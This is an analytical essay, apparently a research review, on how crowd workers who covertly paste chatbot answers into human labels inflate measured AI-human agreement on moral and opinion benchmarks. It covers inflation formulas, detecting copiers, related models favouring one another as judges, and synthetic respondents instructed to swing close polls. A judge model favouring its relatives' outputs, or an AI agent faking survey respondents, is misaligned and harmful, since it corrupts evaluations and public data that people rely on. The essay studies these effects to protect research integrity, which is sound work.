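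| Model that the simulated workers copied | New score | EM | Agreement with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Phi | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

EM did at least as well with every model except GPT-4, probably because workers who copied a weaker model disagreed with the crowd often enough to look careless, while those who copied GPT-4 looked conscientious. All five models are old, and today's chatbots probably resemble GPT-4 more than the small models in this respect, so the first row is the best guide to current data. On the toxicity labels, the new score did best with all five models, though with GPT-4 it led by only 0.91 to 0.89.

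A researcher using this method has to guess which chatbots the workers used. If there are several candidates, Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating the score for each and keeping the lowest. In nearly every case, having the model answer half the questions was enough to beat a version of the score that makes no allowance for the model.

### Cleaning the data can make the comparison worse

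Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested detection and did not measure how much the copied labels would raise another model's agreement score. Their results still matter for circular agreement, because a researcher who can inspect only clicks may drop the workers who disagree most with the others. If copiers agree with the crowd more than honest workers do, that filter removes honest workers. In a crowd of 100 with ten copiers, dropping 20 honest workers raises *c* from 10% to 12.5%.

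The new score avoids this problem, but a person who honestly shares the model's opinion on every item also scores zero. Excluding low scorers would therefore remove the people who most resemble the model, and measured agreement could fall below true agreement. Even in the simulation, some of the original workers scored lower than the average copier. The score is safer as a warning about a dataset, or as a way to choose whose work to investigate, than as an automatic filter.

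It also works best if people either answer a question themselves or copy the model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that workers who combine their own opinion with a model's can sometimes outscore honest ones, but consider this strategy complex and impractical. Simpler versions may be common. The workers who saw suggested tags in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* accepted most of them and rejected others, without trying to beat a scoring system.

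Human–human agreement is no better as a warning sign. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among many raters that corrects for chance. In a group of 19 people rating films, alpha stayed at 0.199. In a group of 43 judging whether politicians' statements about COVID-19 were true, it rose from 0.098 to 0.100. If everyone rated about the same number of items, *c* was roughly 5% in the film group and 2% in the COVID-19 group.

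Replacing a film rater with random labels lowered alpha to 0.164, so alpha was sensitive to a careless rater but not to a model. He and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a model can stand in for a human rater. As a simulation of contamination, its result agrees with the calculation that pasted answers hardly change the human ceiling. The researchers did not use the altered groups to score other models.

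### Smaller effects, shifted averages and reversed polls

Simulations of other outcomes show that hidden model answers can push results in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one by Asher and colleagues in which a treatment effect of 0.40 standard deviations fell to 0.36 when 10% of participants used AI. This is the expected result if those participants did not respond to the treatment, since 90% of 0.40 is 0.36. Asher and colleagues estimate in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* that cheating at about the rate they observed could force researchers to recruit up to 30% more participants. Unresponsive answers dilute the difference between groups that an experiment is designed to detect, but in an agreement study, a model's answers can create the very similarity between people and the model that is being measured.

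According to Sehgal and colleagues, the letter by Westwood and Frederick projects inflation of 2.3 percentage points at a 4.4% rate of AI assistance. If the projection simply mixes two kinds of answer, the assisted answers must differ from the unaided ones by about 52 points on average (2.3 divided by 0.044). That is about twice the gap in the earlier illustration for matching labels. With the same 52-point gap, the 1% rate in the chat histories would add only about half a point. Rothschild and colleagues complain that the letter skipped routine quality controls. Their complaint concerns the 4.4% rate and would not reduce the 52-point gap.

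A field result resembles one of these simulations in reverse. Grace Zhang and colleagues, who tested seven survey platforms for AI agents, asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. When the researchers removed everyone who had failed an AI test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person figure. The removed answers had clearly raised the average, but they may have reflected the participants' own opinions rather than a model's, since people who use AI for surveys presumably approve of it more than others do.

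Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. He calculated that adding 10 to 52 synthetic respondents, all programmed to favour the same candidate, would have changed who was ahead. Moving the new leader outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 synthetic respondents.

These numbers are small because the polls were close. Suppose 826 of 1,600 people support one candidate and 774 support the other. Adding 53 answers for the second candidate puts that candidate ahead by one answer. The added answers make up 3.2% of the new total and raise the candidate's share from 48.4% to 50.0%, a change of less than two percentage points.

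Average agreement has no such tipping point. With the same 3.2% of labels pasted and a gap of 0.25, a model's score rises by 0.008. A majority label can flip as a poll result can, but only on items where people are almost evenly split, and a benchmark score averages over many items where they aren't. The nearest equivalent to a close election is a ranking of models. If two models' true scores differ by 0.005 and only the lower-scoring one gains 0.008 from the pasted answers, they change places.

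Westwood's calculation also assumes that someone deliberately instructs the synthetic respondents. Without instructions, his agent chose the Democratic candidate for 2028 in 56.3% of trials and the Republican in 38.3%, a net Democratic gain of 18 for every 100 answers. If that preference applied to the 2024 polls, cancelling a lead of 52 would take about 290 answers, and only a Republican lead could be cancelled this way. Workers who paste answers to save time resemble the uninstructed agent more than the instructed one.

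### Answers given in someone else's character

Westwood's agent answered each survey as an assigned persona with a specified age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party. In sample answers, the agent supported strict climate regulation when given a Democratic persona and opposed it when given a Republican one.

Inflation could be much lower if the contaminating model answers as a range of personas. Suppose half of all people support a regulation, and so does the tested model. If the contaminating model also supports it and workers paste its usual answer, every pasted label matches the tested model. If it answers as personas who split evenly, as people do, only half the pasted labels match, the same share as for real human labels, so there is no inflation. This holds even if the individual answers are crude stereotypes, because the score depends only on how many labels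 match.

In practice, a persona may change a model's answers less than this. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes earlier work with OpinionQA, a set of questions from US opinion polls. When asked to answer as members of a group, most models moved closer to that group's opinions, but only modestly. The simulated respondents in *Answering the persona, not the person* also chose the most popular option about twice as often as people did.

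Personas may do especially little to change a model's answers to moral questions. Westwood gave his agent the Need for Chaos scale, which measures how much someone wants society's institutions torn down. Across 300 personas, the agent never endorsed two of the statements, and its average score was 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. Westwood attributes this partly to the model's safety training, and found that a small change to the prompt corrected it. A persona also gives little guidance on many vignettes. It is hard to infer from someone's being 52 and living in Ohio whether they would think a tenant may keep a deposit refunded twice, so the model may give its usual verdict.

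Personas matter mainly for agents that complete whole surveys. A hurried worker who pastes one vignette into a model has little reason to give it a persona, and will probably get the model's default answer.

### The simulation that would settle the size of the effect

No published study seems to have replaced a share of people's moral or opinion labels with model answers and then rescored several models. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* covers only no replacement and full replacement, by scoring Llama against people's labels and against GPT-4's. It did not test mixtures of the two, and its labels were for conversation themes.

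A suitable study would start with moral labels collected before ChatGPT's release and keep each worker's individual answers. Unpublished labels would be best, because a tested model may have seen published ones in training. Having seen them would raise its agreement with people and make the inflation look too small.

The researchers would then collect answers to the same items from several popular chatbots, with and without personas, using short prompts like those a hurried worker might type. Next they would replace 1%, 10% and 30% of the human labels with these answers. The pattern of replacement also matters, so they would need to compare replacing scattered labels to replacing all of a worker's labels, and copying spread evenly across items to copying only on hard ones. Adding some workers who click at random would show how much careless answers hide the inflation.

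Researchers would score the contaminating model, its relatives and models from other developers on every version of the data. The scores should include how often labels match, agreement with the majority label, correlations and distances between distributions, alongside human–human agreement. Repeating each replacement many times would show how much the result depends on which workers are the copiers.

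If agreement is measured by how often labels match and model answers replace human ones at random, the formula already gives the average inflation, provided the researchers know how often each pair of models agrees. The simulation would be more informative when agreement is measured against majority labels, or when copying is limited to a few workers or items. It would also show directly whether the ranking of the tested models changes.

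Such a study would not need a very large dataset, because the tested model's answers stay the same and only the replaced labels can change its score. With 5,000 labels, a *c* of 10% and the agreement rates from the earlier illustration, the inflation would be 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.0025. This assumes that a model's chance of matching the chatbot on an item is unrelated to its chance of matching the person.

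The main weakness would still be that the cheater's behavior is invented. Researchers could reduce this weakness by asking people to label items without help, under supervision, and then to label the same items some weeks later with a chatbot available. Replacing each person's unaided answers with their assisted ones would capture which questions they ask the chatbot about and which suggestions they reject. People might behave differently when they know the researcher allows a chatbot, but their answers would still model covert use better than raw output copied on every item.

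## Why models related to the workers' chatbot gain most

Until someone runs that simulation, the best way to judge whether pasted answers could change a ranking is to combine the inflation formula with measurements of how alike models are. A tested model's inflation is *c* times the gap between its agreement with the contaminating model, M, and its agreement with people. Suppose two tested models have the same true agreement, but R belongs to the same family as the workers' chatbot and U doesn't. Subtracting U's inflation from R's leaves

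extra gain for R = *c* · [A(R,M) − A(U,M)]

If R gives the chatbot's answer on 90% of items and U gives it on 80%, R gains 0.01 more than U at *c* = 10% and 0.001 more at *c* = 1%. As before, this assumes workers are equally likely to paste on every item and would otherwise have given typical answers.

### When the weaker model comes out ahead

An extra gain of 0.01 matters only if the models' true scores are close. Suppose model B truly agrees with people 66% of the time and model A 65% of the time, but A matches the chatbot's answers 90% of the time and B only 80%. Their measured scores are

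A: 0.65 + 0.25*c*  B: 0.66 + 0.14*c*

The two are equal when 0.11*c* = 0.01, which gives a *c* of about 9.1%. Above that, A overtakes B. At *c* = 30%, A scores 0.725 and B 0.702, so the researcher would report a clear win for the model that is really slightly worse. In general, if B's true lead is *d* and A matches the chatbot more often by *g*, the order flips when

*c* > *d* / (*d* + *g*)

| B's true lead | A matches the chatbot 0.02 more often | 0.05 more often | 0.10 more often |
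|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 17% | 9.1% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 38% | 23% |

At a *c* of 1%, the working value for a large Prolific sample, a model that matches the chatbot 0.10 more often than another model can offset a lead of only about 0.001 in the other model's true agreement with people.

Even without contamination, few benchmarks can measure leads that small. If A and B give different answers on a tenth of the items, and each item has two options and one label, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.10/n). A benchmark therefore needs about 4,000 items for a lead of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. In the tests by Machidon and colleagues, about three items out of 500 separated the first-place model from the third. That order is weak evidence of which model is better, with or without pasted answers. Contamination is a greater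 danger for large benchmarks, because researchers have good statistical reason to trust a small lead there.

### Shared mistakes on exam questions

All this depends on related models answering more alike than unrelated ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using over 350 models and three datasets. Two datasets came from public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice exam questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's Helm provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs, and rated 450 of those pairs themselves.

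Two accurate models will agree on most exam questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On average, they did so 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, whereas random guesses would match 12.7% and 33.3% of the time. For the résumés, the researchers correlated two models' deviations from the human ratings.

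They then used regression to estimate how much sharing a company or an architecture (the basic design of the network) adds to the resemblance between two models of given accuracy. An appendix repeats the analysis for agreement on all items, right or wrong.

| Effect on resemblance | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, errors only | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
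| Same architecture, errors only | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Same company, all items | +0.053 | +0.012 | +0.034 |
| Same architecture, all items | +0.060 | no data | no data |

The lower two rows apply to pasted answers, because the formula for R's extra gain uses agreement on every item. If moral labels behaved like exam questions, a model from the same company as the chatbot would gain an extra 0.005 at *c* = 10% using the Hugging Face figure, or 0.001 using the Helm figure. If the model also shared the chatbot's architecture, the extra gain based on Hugging Face would be 0.011.

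Models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same company. On Helm, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of shared wrong answers was 0.14 higher than that of two average models, about six times the effect of coming from the same company. In one of the closest pairs on that leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

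Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others, which amounts to a *c* of 100%. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, and in several cases the gain was largest for models from the same company. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost a point whenever they were right and the key was wrong.

An earlier, smaller analysis had similar results. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, William Bradley (2024) grouped 37 models by the wrong answers they shared on a similar exam. Anthropic's models formed one cluster and most of Meta's Llama models formed another, but every pair of models, related or not, shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

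These results are only indirect evidence about values. Exam questions have right answers, and two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is a tempting mistake. Models that share a misconception about physics may still disagree about whether loyalty to a friend excuses a lie. The résumé ratings are closer to moral labels, since how well someone suits a job is partly a matter of opinion, and the company effect in those ratings was small on either measure.

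### Judges that favour their relatives' pupils

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how favouritism between models fades as they become more distantly related. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained one copy of a small open model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The two trained copies (the "students") then answered the questions in the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks, and a judging model picked the better answer to each question.

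Each student had two judges, its own teacher and the other student's teacher. To compute the score, the researchers took the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under both teachers, then averaged the two students' percentages. If a student won half its contests on average, a score of 23.6% would mean it won about 62% when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did.

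Li and colleagues then replaced the judges with models related to the teachers. They distinguished models in the same series as a teacher from those only in the same family, which is a broader group.

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Judges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| Same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

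Most of the favouritism disappeared with one step away from the teacher, and nearly all of it with two. It didn't always appear even when the teacher and judge were the same model. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers and judges, the score for the Mistral students was −0.1%.

These percentages can't go into the formula as values of A(R,M) − A(U,M), because the judges were comparing pieces of writing and responded strongly to style and formatting. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when they removed the formatting. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that related models use similar wording, with the most similarity between versions of one model, less between sizes, and less again between other models from the same lab. A click on "wrong" has no style or formatting,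 but a shared taste in what makes an answer good might still carry over to moral labels. There is some sign of such a taste, because the favouritism was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

In a newer experiment that more closely resembles labelling, related models had almost no advantage. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) gave six small models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, written rules for a helper in an emotional-support conversation. The models judged whether the helper had met each rule or violated it, or whether the rule didn't apply. All six read the same dialogues, so none could favour a related model's writing. Agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.005 higher between models from the same company than between models from different companies, and the difference was not statistically significant. Han and Kim began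 the study because they had informally noticed the opposite.

The comparison had only three related pairs, since it used two models per company. In one part of the data, a set of short dialogues built to test borderline cases, related models did agree slightly more (by 0.021). Applying a written rule also leaves less room for values than judging a dilemma does. Still, this is the best available comparison of recent related models choosing from fixed options, and it suggests that a good part of what Li and colleagues measured would not appear in clicked answers.

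### Opinions and moral verdicts

Few researchers have directly compared the opinions of related models, and their results conflict. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, asked ten models about 20 subjects, including abortion, immigration and free speech, and placed each answer on a scale from −1 to +1. They then averaged the distance between each pair of models over all the questions. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were close together. The two Llama models were not notably similar, nor were the two DeepSeek models or the two IBM Granite models. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, however, was close to the GPT models.

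The two GPT models may look similar partly because they often refused to answer. For this comparison the researchers scored a refusal as 0, the same as a neutral answer, and the GPT models refused more than any others when asked directly. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo gave a usable answer only 9% of the time and GPT-4o 24%. Shared refusals make two models look alike on this measure, but a worker cannot copy an answer the chatbot refuses to give. The same scoring could help explain Qwen's position, since its direct answers were the mildest of the ten and so were close to the 0 given to refusals.

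The distances between models within the other families also exaggerate how often those models would choose different options. On women's rights, DeepSeek 2.5 averaged −0.49 and DeepSeek 3 averaged −0.76, which differ in strength but fall on the same side. On each of women's rights, gay rights, abortion, immigration and the environment, all ten models' averages were on the same side. If the only choices were "agree" and "disagree", many models in the same family would give the same answer despite their different scores, and so would many unrelated models.

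In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) measured how acceptable about 20 models rated behaviour such as divorce or tax evasion in different countries. They then correlated each model's scores with every other model's. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were strongly correlated, and the three sizes of the much older GPT-2 clustered together on one of the two surveys. Other families were less uniform. On the Pew Research Center questions, the correlation between a model's scores and the opinions of the people surveyed was −0.60 for Llama 2 70B, −0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.15 for Llama 3 8B.

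The GPT result is weaker than it looks because the researchers used a different method for OpenAI's chat models. They asked those models for a number, but scored the others using the probabilities each model gave to words such as "right" and "wrong". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o therefore shared a method as well as a developer. The researchers also asked the models about opinion in a named country, which tests a model's knowledge of other people's morals as much as its own moral judgments.

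A newer experiment also supports the family idea. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), language models played the parts of 368 people debating AI policy. The models differed substantially less from one another when the panel was all Gemini models than when it mixed models from several companies.

The moral data of Machidon and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their four open models are all related, since two are Google's Gemma models and two are Slovene models built on Gemma. On the question about the reasons behind excuses, these four agreed with one another only 52.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the three leading models. On the items about which option would make people better off, Gemma 12B matched the human majority 50.5% of the time and Gemma 27B 87.9%. Since each item had two options, the two models must have given different answers on at least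 37% of the items. Size probably explains much of this, because small models make more outright mistakes. Workers mostly use large commercial chatbots, and evaluators mostly test them, so the failures of a small open model are less relevant to the usual case.

One-word answers are a cleaner test of arbitrary preferences. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a cheese, a virtue and 93 other things, eight times each. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the study, 56 had a relative as their closest match on unusual answers. We would expect about 43 if models differed only in how often and how far they strayed from the popular answer. The effect is modest, and it emerged only when Parikh pooled whole families, since no single pair of models stood out.

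The studies support a small average advantage for related models, but with so many exceptions that an evaluator can't assume it for any given pair. The most useful figure would compare how often a current commercial chatbot and a rival each give the same moral label as the chatbot's successor, but nobody has published it.

### Where the resemblance comes from

Knowing why models resemble each other helps predict which ones will. A language model is first trained on an enormous collection of text (pretraining), and related models are often trained on much the same text. Developers rarely disclose what it contains, so there is little direct evidence about its effect on values. The available evidence suggests that pretraining also makes models from different companies alike. Parikh tested several open models after pretraining but before they were trained to follow instructions. Among the answers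 most common across the 105 finished models, these pretrained models already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. A cause that affects every model family raises A(R,M) and A(U,M) together, so it adds to the inflation of all the tested models but not to R's advantage over U.

Related models may also share a base model, the pretrained model that a developer trains further to make a chatbot. This can make two models nearly identical. Kim and colleagues found that when two Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One of the two appears to be an extension of the other that can also read images. But later training can undo much of the similarity. DeepSeek developed two releases of its V3 model from the same base, and Parikh found that their most frequent answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. In Bradley's data,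 a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions was unlike every other model, including its own base model.

Training on another model's outputs is the only cause that researchers have tested by experiment. Li and colleagues extended their design by one generation, training a student on its teacher's answers and then a new student on the first student's answers. The original teacher still favoured the new student, with average scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test, close to the 23.6% for a student trained directly on the teacher's answers. The favouritism also grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher. It was much weaker (5.2%) when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them. The same caveat about style applies to all of these scores.

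A model from another company can also be related to ChatGPT if its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Qwen's closeness to the GPT models in the opinion data might be an example, though Kour and colleagues warn that overlapping data or similar training goals could produce the same pattern. Evaluators therefore can't tell from the developer's name alone which tested models pasted answers might favour.

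Finally, a developer may train all its models to follow the same written rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents address the same kind of questions as moral benchmarks, so they are a plausible source of shared verdicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a test of twelve leading models on over 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. The models' priorities differed systematically by family. This fits the idea that shared rules matter, but families also differ in their data and training methods, and the test didn't separate these factors.

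The same study suggests that rules may not produce uniform answers on hard cases. Where the models disagreed most with one another, they broke their developers' rules 5 to 13 times as often, and the researchers found rules that contradicted each other or were open to several readings. To gain a large advantage, a related model would have to give the same answers as the chatbot in those scenarios. Developers also change their rules. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October, so a chatbot that a worker used in 2024 and a model that a researcher tests today may have learned from different documents.

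### What shrinks the advantage

When two tested models give the same answer to an item, either both match the chatbot or neither does. R's extra gain therefore can't exceed *c* times the share of items on which R and U disagree. The three leading models in Machidon and colleagues' study disagreed with one another on 8.8% of moral verdicts, so for a typical pair of them the extra gain at *c* = 10% could be at most 0.009. On the question about reasons, where they disagreed 23.3% of the time, it could be up to 0.023.

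Another set of moral verdicts gives almost the same limit. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 3.5. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average pair agreed 54% of the time, which is close to chance. If a model related to the chatbot gave the same verdict as the chatbot on all 21, and an unrelated model did so on 54% of them, the related model's agreement with the chatbot would be 0.097 higher over all 100 scenarios. The difference of 0.10 in the ranking example is therefore about the largest possible for an average pair on verdicts like these.

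| Basis for A(R,M) − A(U,M) | Difference | Extra gain at *c* = 1% | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, exam questions on Helm (Kim and colleagues) | 0.012 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Same company, exam questions on Hugging Face (Kim and colleagues) | 0.053 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Limit for an average pair, moral scenarios (Madur) | 0.097 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

In practice, a related model would fall short of the limit, because even a single model doesn't always give the same verdict. Madur put each scenario to the five models three times with their step-by-step reasoning mode on and three times with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. The verdict changed between modes in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen, which is about how often two models from rival companies disagreed with each other.

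The limit would be much higher on a benchmark with only hard cases. On the 21 disputed scenarios it is 0.46, which would allow an extra gain of 0.046 at *c* = 10%. This is an extreme case, because Madur picked those scenarios because the models disagreed about them. But evaluators who drop easy items to make a benchmark harder also raise the limit, so pasted answers can change their rankings more easily.

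On most items, then, the main limit on the family advantage is that all leading models give similar answers. They do so on less serious matters too. In 20 of Parikh's categories with comparable human data, the most popular answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of people's first answers. GPT-4's and Llama's conversation tags were also similar, with an F1 of 0.62. This similarity limits distortion of the models' ranking, but it doesn't keep their scores from being inflated.

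The advantage also shrinks over time. Kour and colleagues found that newer versions took stronger positions than older ones in the same family, and advised against assuming that a new version keeps the old one's opinions. Claude's one-word answers became more like other models' for several generations, then less like them in some of the latest releases. The favouritism that Li and colleagues measured was also weaker when the judge came from an older series. Human labels may stay in use for years after workers pasted in a chatbot's answers, so a model released in 2026 and tested on labels from 2023 is at most distantly related to the chatbot the workers used.

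Workers don't all use the same chatbot either. The donated ChatGPT histories span several generations of OpenAI's models, and most of the donors used other AI services too. When several models supply the pasted answers, the extra gain is *c* times an average:

extra gain for R = *c* · Σ *w*ₘ [A(R,m) − A(U,m)]

*w*ₘ is the share of the pasted answers that came from model m. Suppose R is a new OpenAI model and U is a new Google model. Half of the pasted answers come from a recent ChatGPT model, which R matches 0.10 more often than U does, and a fifth come from older ChatGPT models, which R matches 0.03 more often. Another fifth come from Gemini, which U matches 0.10 more often, and the last tenth come from Claude, which R and U match equally often. The average difference is 0.05 + 0.006 − 0.02, or 0.036 in R's favour. At *c* = 10%, R's extra gain falls from 0.010 to under 0.004, and *c* must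 now reach 22% instead of 9% for R to overtake a model with a true lead of 0.01.

That average describes a large crowd over a long period. If a researcher collects all the labels within a few weeks, the pasted ones will come from fewer versions of each chatbot. In a small dataset, nearly all the pasted labels could come from one heavy user with one favourite model. That model, or its next minor update, would then get close to the full advantage when tested, because there would be few pasted labels from other models to dilute it.

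## How much of the published agreement hidden model answers could explain

Pasted model answers can explain a published agreement figure only if workers could have pasted them when researchers collected the human labels, and if a believable share of pasted labels would produce that figure. Some of the best-known evidence that models judge as people do fails the first condition.

### Ratings older than ChatGPT

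Dillion and colleagues took the human ratings behind their 0.95 correlation from five papers published between 2015 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the people who gave those ratings had no chatbot to ask. The correlation may have other flaws, but hidden model answers did not inflate it.

Even in a newer dataset, pasted answers could not easily produce a figure like this. Suppose the true correlation were 0.90 and the model's ratings varied as much across scenarios as the human averages. Workers would have to copy 30% of their ratings from the model being tested to raise the correlation to 0.95, or 43% if the true correlation were 0.85. If the true correlation is already 0.95, a *c* of 10% adds less than 0.01.

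### Ratings that models may have seen in training

Old ratings have a different weakness. Once researchers publish them, they can end up in the text that developers use to train models, and a model that has learned the ratings can repeat them. This raises agreement with old, published ratings, whereas answers that people covertly paste from a model raise agreement with new ones.

Dillion and colleagues checked for such leakage and concluded that GPT-3.5 had not merely memorised the scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, were not convinced. They reworded 30 of the scenarios, changing the meaning of each by altering only a few words, or sometimes a single letter. On Prolific, 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both: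 GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on answers from psychology experiments.

| Original → reworded scenario | People's average | GPT-4o mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |

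The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording a typical scenario changed people's average rating by 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to familiar wording than to meaning, and did well on the originals because their training data contained similar sentences. That is plausible for these four models, although newer ones might respond to the changed word more often. But it doesn't show that any model was trained on the *ratings*. Many sentences on the internet say it is wrong to humiliate old men, and a model could learn that judgment from them without being trained on a psychologist's dataset.

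The workers in this experiment could have used a chatbot, and the possible effect can be estimated from the published averages. If a fraction *c* of the ratings came from GPT-4o mini, the average human rating for each scenario is (measured average − *c* × model's rating) / (1 − *c*). If *c* is 10%, removing the model's ratings lowers the correlation by less than 0.01 for the original scenarios, but from 0.53 to about 0.29 for the reworded ones. If *c* is 1%, the correlation for the reworded scenarios falls to 0.51. The effect is larger for the reworded scenarios because people's averages lie near the middle of the scale while the model's lie near the ends, so a few pasted ratings account for much of the variation.

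### How little a correlation of 0.95 requires

The critics also complain that a high correlation can hide large differences between judgments, as it did in Matthew Grizzard's comparison of ChatGPT with people. According to Ohio State University, one of the study's two models gave only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other only 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values.

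The 30 original scenarios show why such clumping barely affects the correlation. Each has a human average either below −1.9 or above +2.3, so a rater who gave every bad act −4 and every good act +4 would correlate with people at 0.99. On scenarios like these, the correlation mostly measures whether a model can tell cruelty from kindness, and contamination isn't needed to explain why models can do that. The full set of 464 scenarios is more varied, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from a car, so it was a somewhat harder test.

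Dillion and colleagues themselves pointed out exceptions. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. The model also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers did not strongly claim that models generally judge as people do, and they thought human participants were "safe for now".

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable in several ways. As Schröder and colleagues summarize the reply, a researcher can never be sure that a model will match people on a new question without checking it against human data, and a researcher who has that data could simply use it instead of the model. This argument holds only if the human data came from humans, which is easier to guarantee for a study from 2015 than for one from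 2025.

### Annotators who could not plausibly have cheated

The most striking result from labels collected since ChatGPT's release comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who classified political science texts under the same instructions as 13 models. On the seven of the 14 tasks where the three human coders agreed least, their agreement with one another averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between models and people on those tasks ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, excluding the oldest model, Mistral 7B. On the other seven tasks, agreement among people was 0.61, and agreement between the same models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64.

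Hidden model answers could explain why models agree with people more than people agree with each other, because pasted labels raise a model's score much faster than they raise human–human agreement. But these coders were the researchers themselves, who worked independently, without discussing hard cases or consulting outside information. They had no financial reason to rush, and secretly using a chatbot would have ruined their own study.

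The amount of cheating required is also implausibly large. Suppose the best model's true agreement with people on the harder tasks were 0.28, the same as human–human agreement. If we treat alpha as a weighted average, which is roughly right, raising it to 0.44 takes a *c* of (0.44 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or 22%. One of the three authors would have had to take two-thirds of their labels from a chatbot, even if the tested model always gave the same label as the chatbot. But the reported spread of the models' answers implies that two models typically agreed on about 85% of these texts, an alpha of very roughly 0.55. The required *c* is then close to 60%, or nearly all the labels that two of the three authors submitted. A *c* of only 1% to 4% would explain the lowest model score, 0.29, but with 100 texts per task, a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance.

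A more likely explanation is that people apply vague instructions unevenly. Both people's quirks reduce agreement between two people, while only one person's quirks reduce agreement between a person and a consistent model. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* gives an example using the Glasgow Norms, a collection of word ratings published in 2019 that contains no pasted chatbot answers. GPT-4's ratings of how positive or negative words were in context correlated with the published ones at 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the average individual. By one measure, researchers had to average the ratings of 11 people to beat GPT-4.

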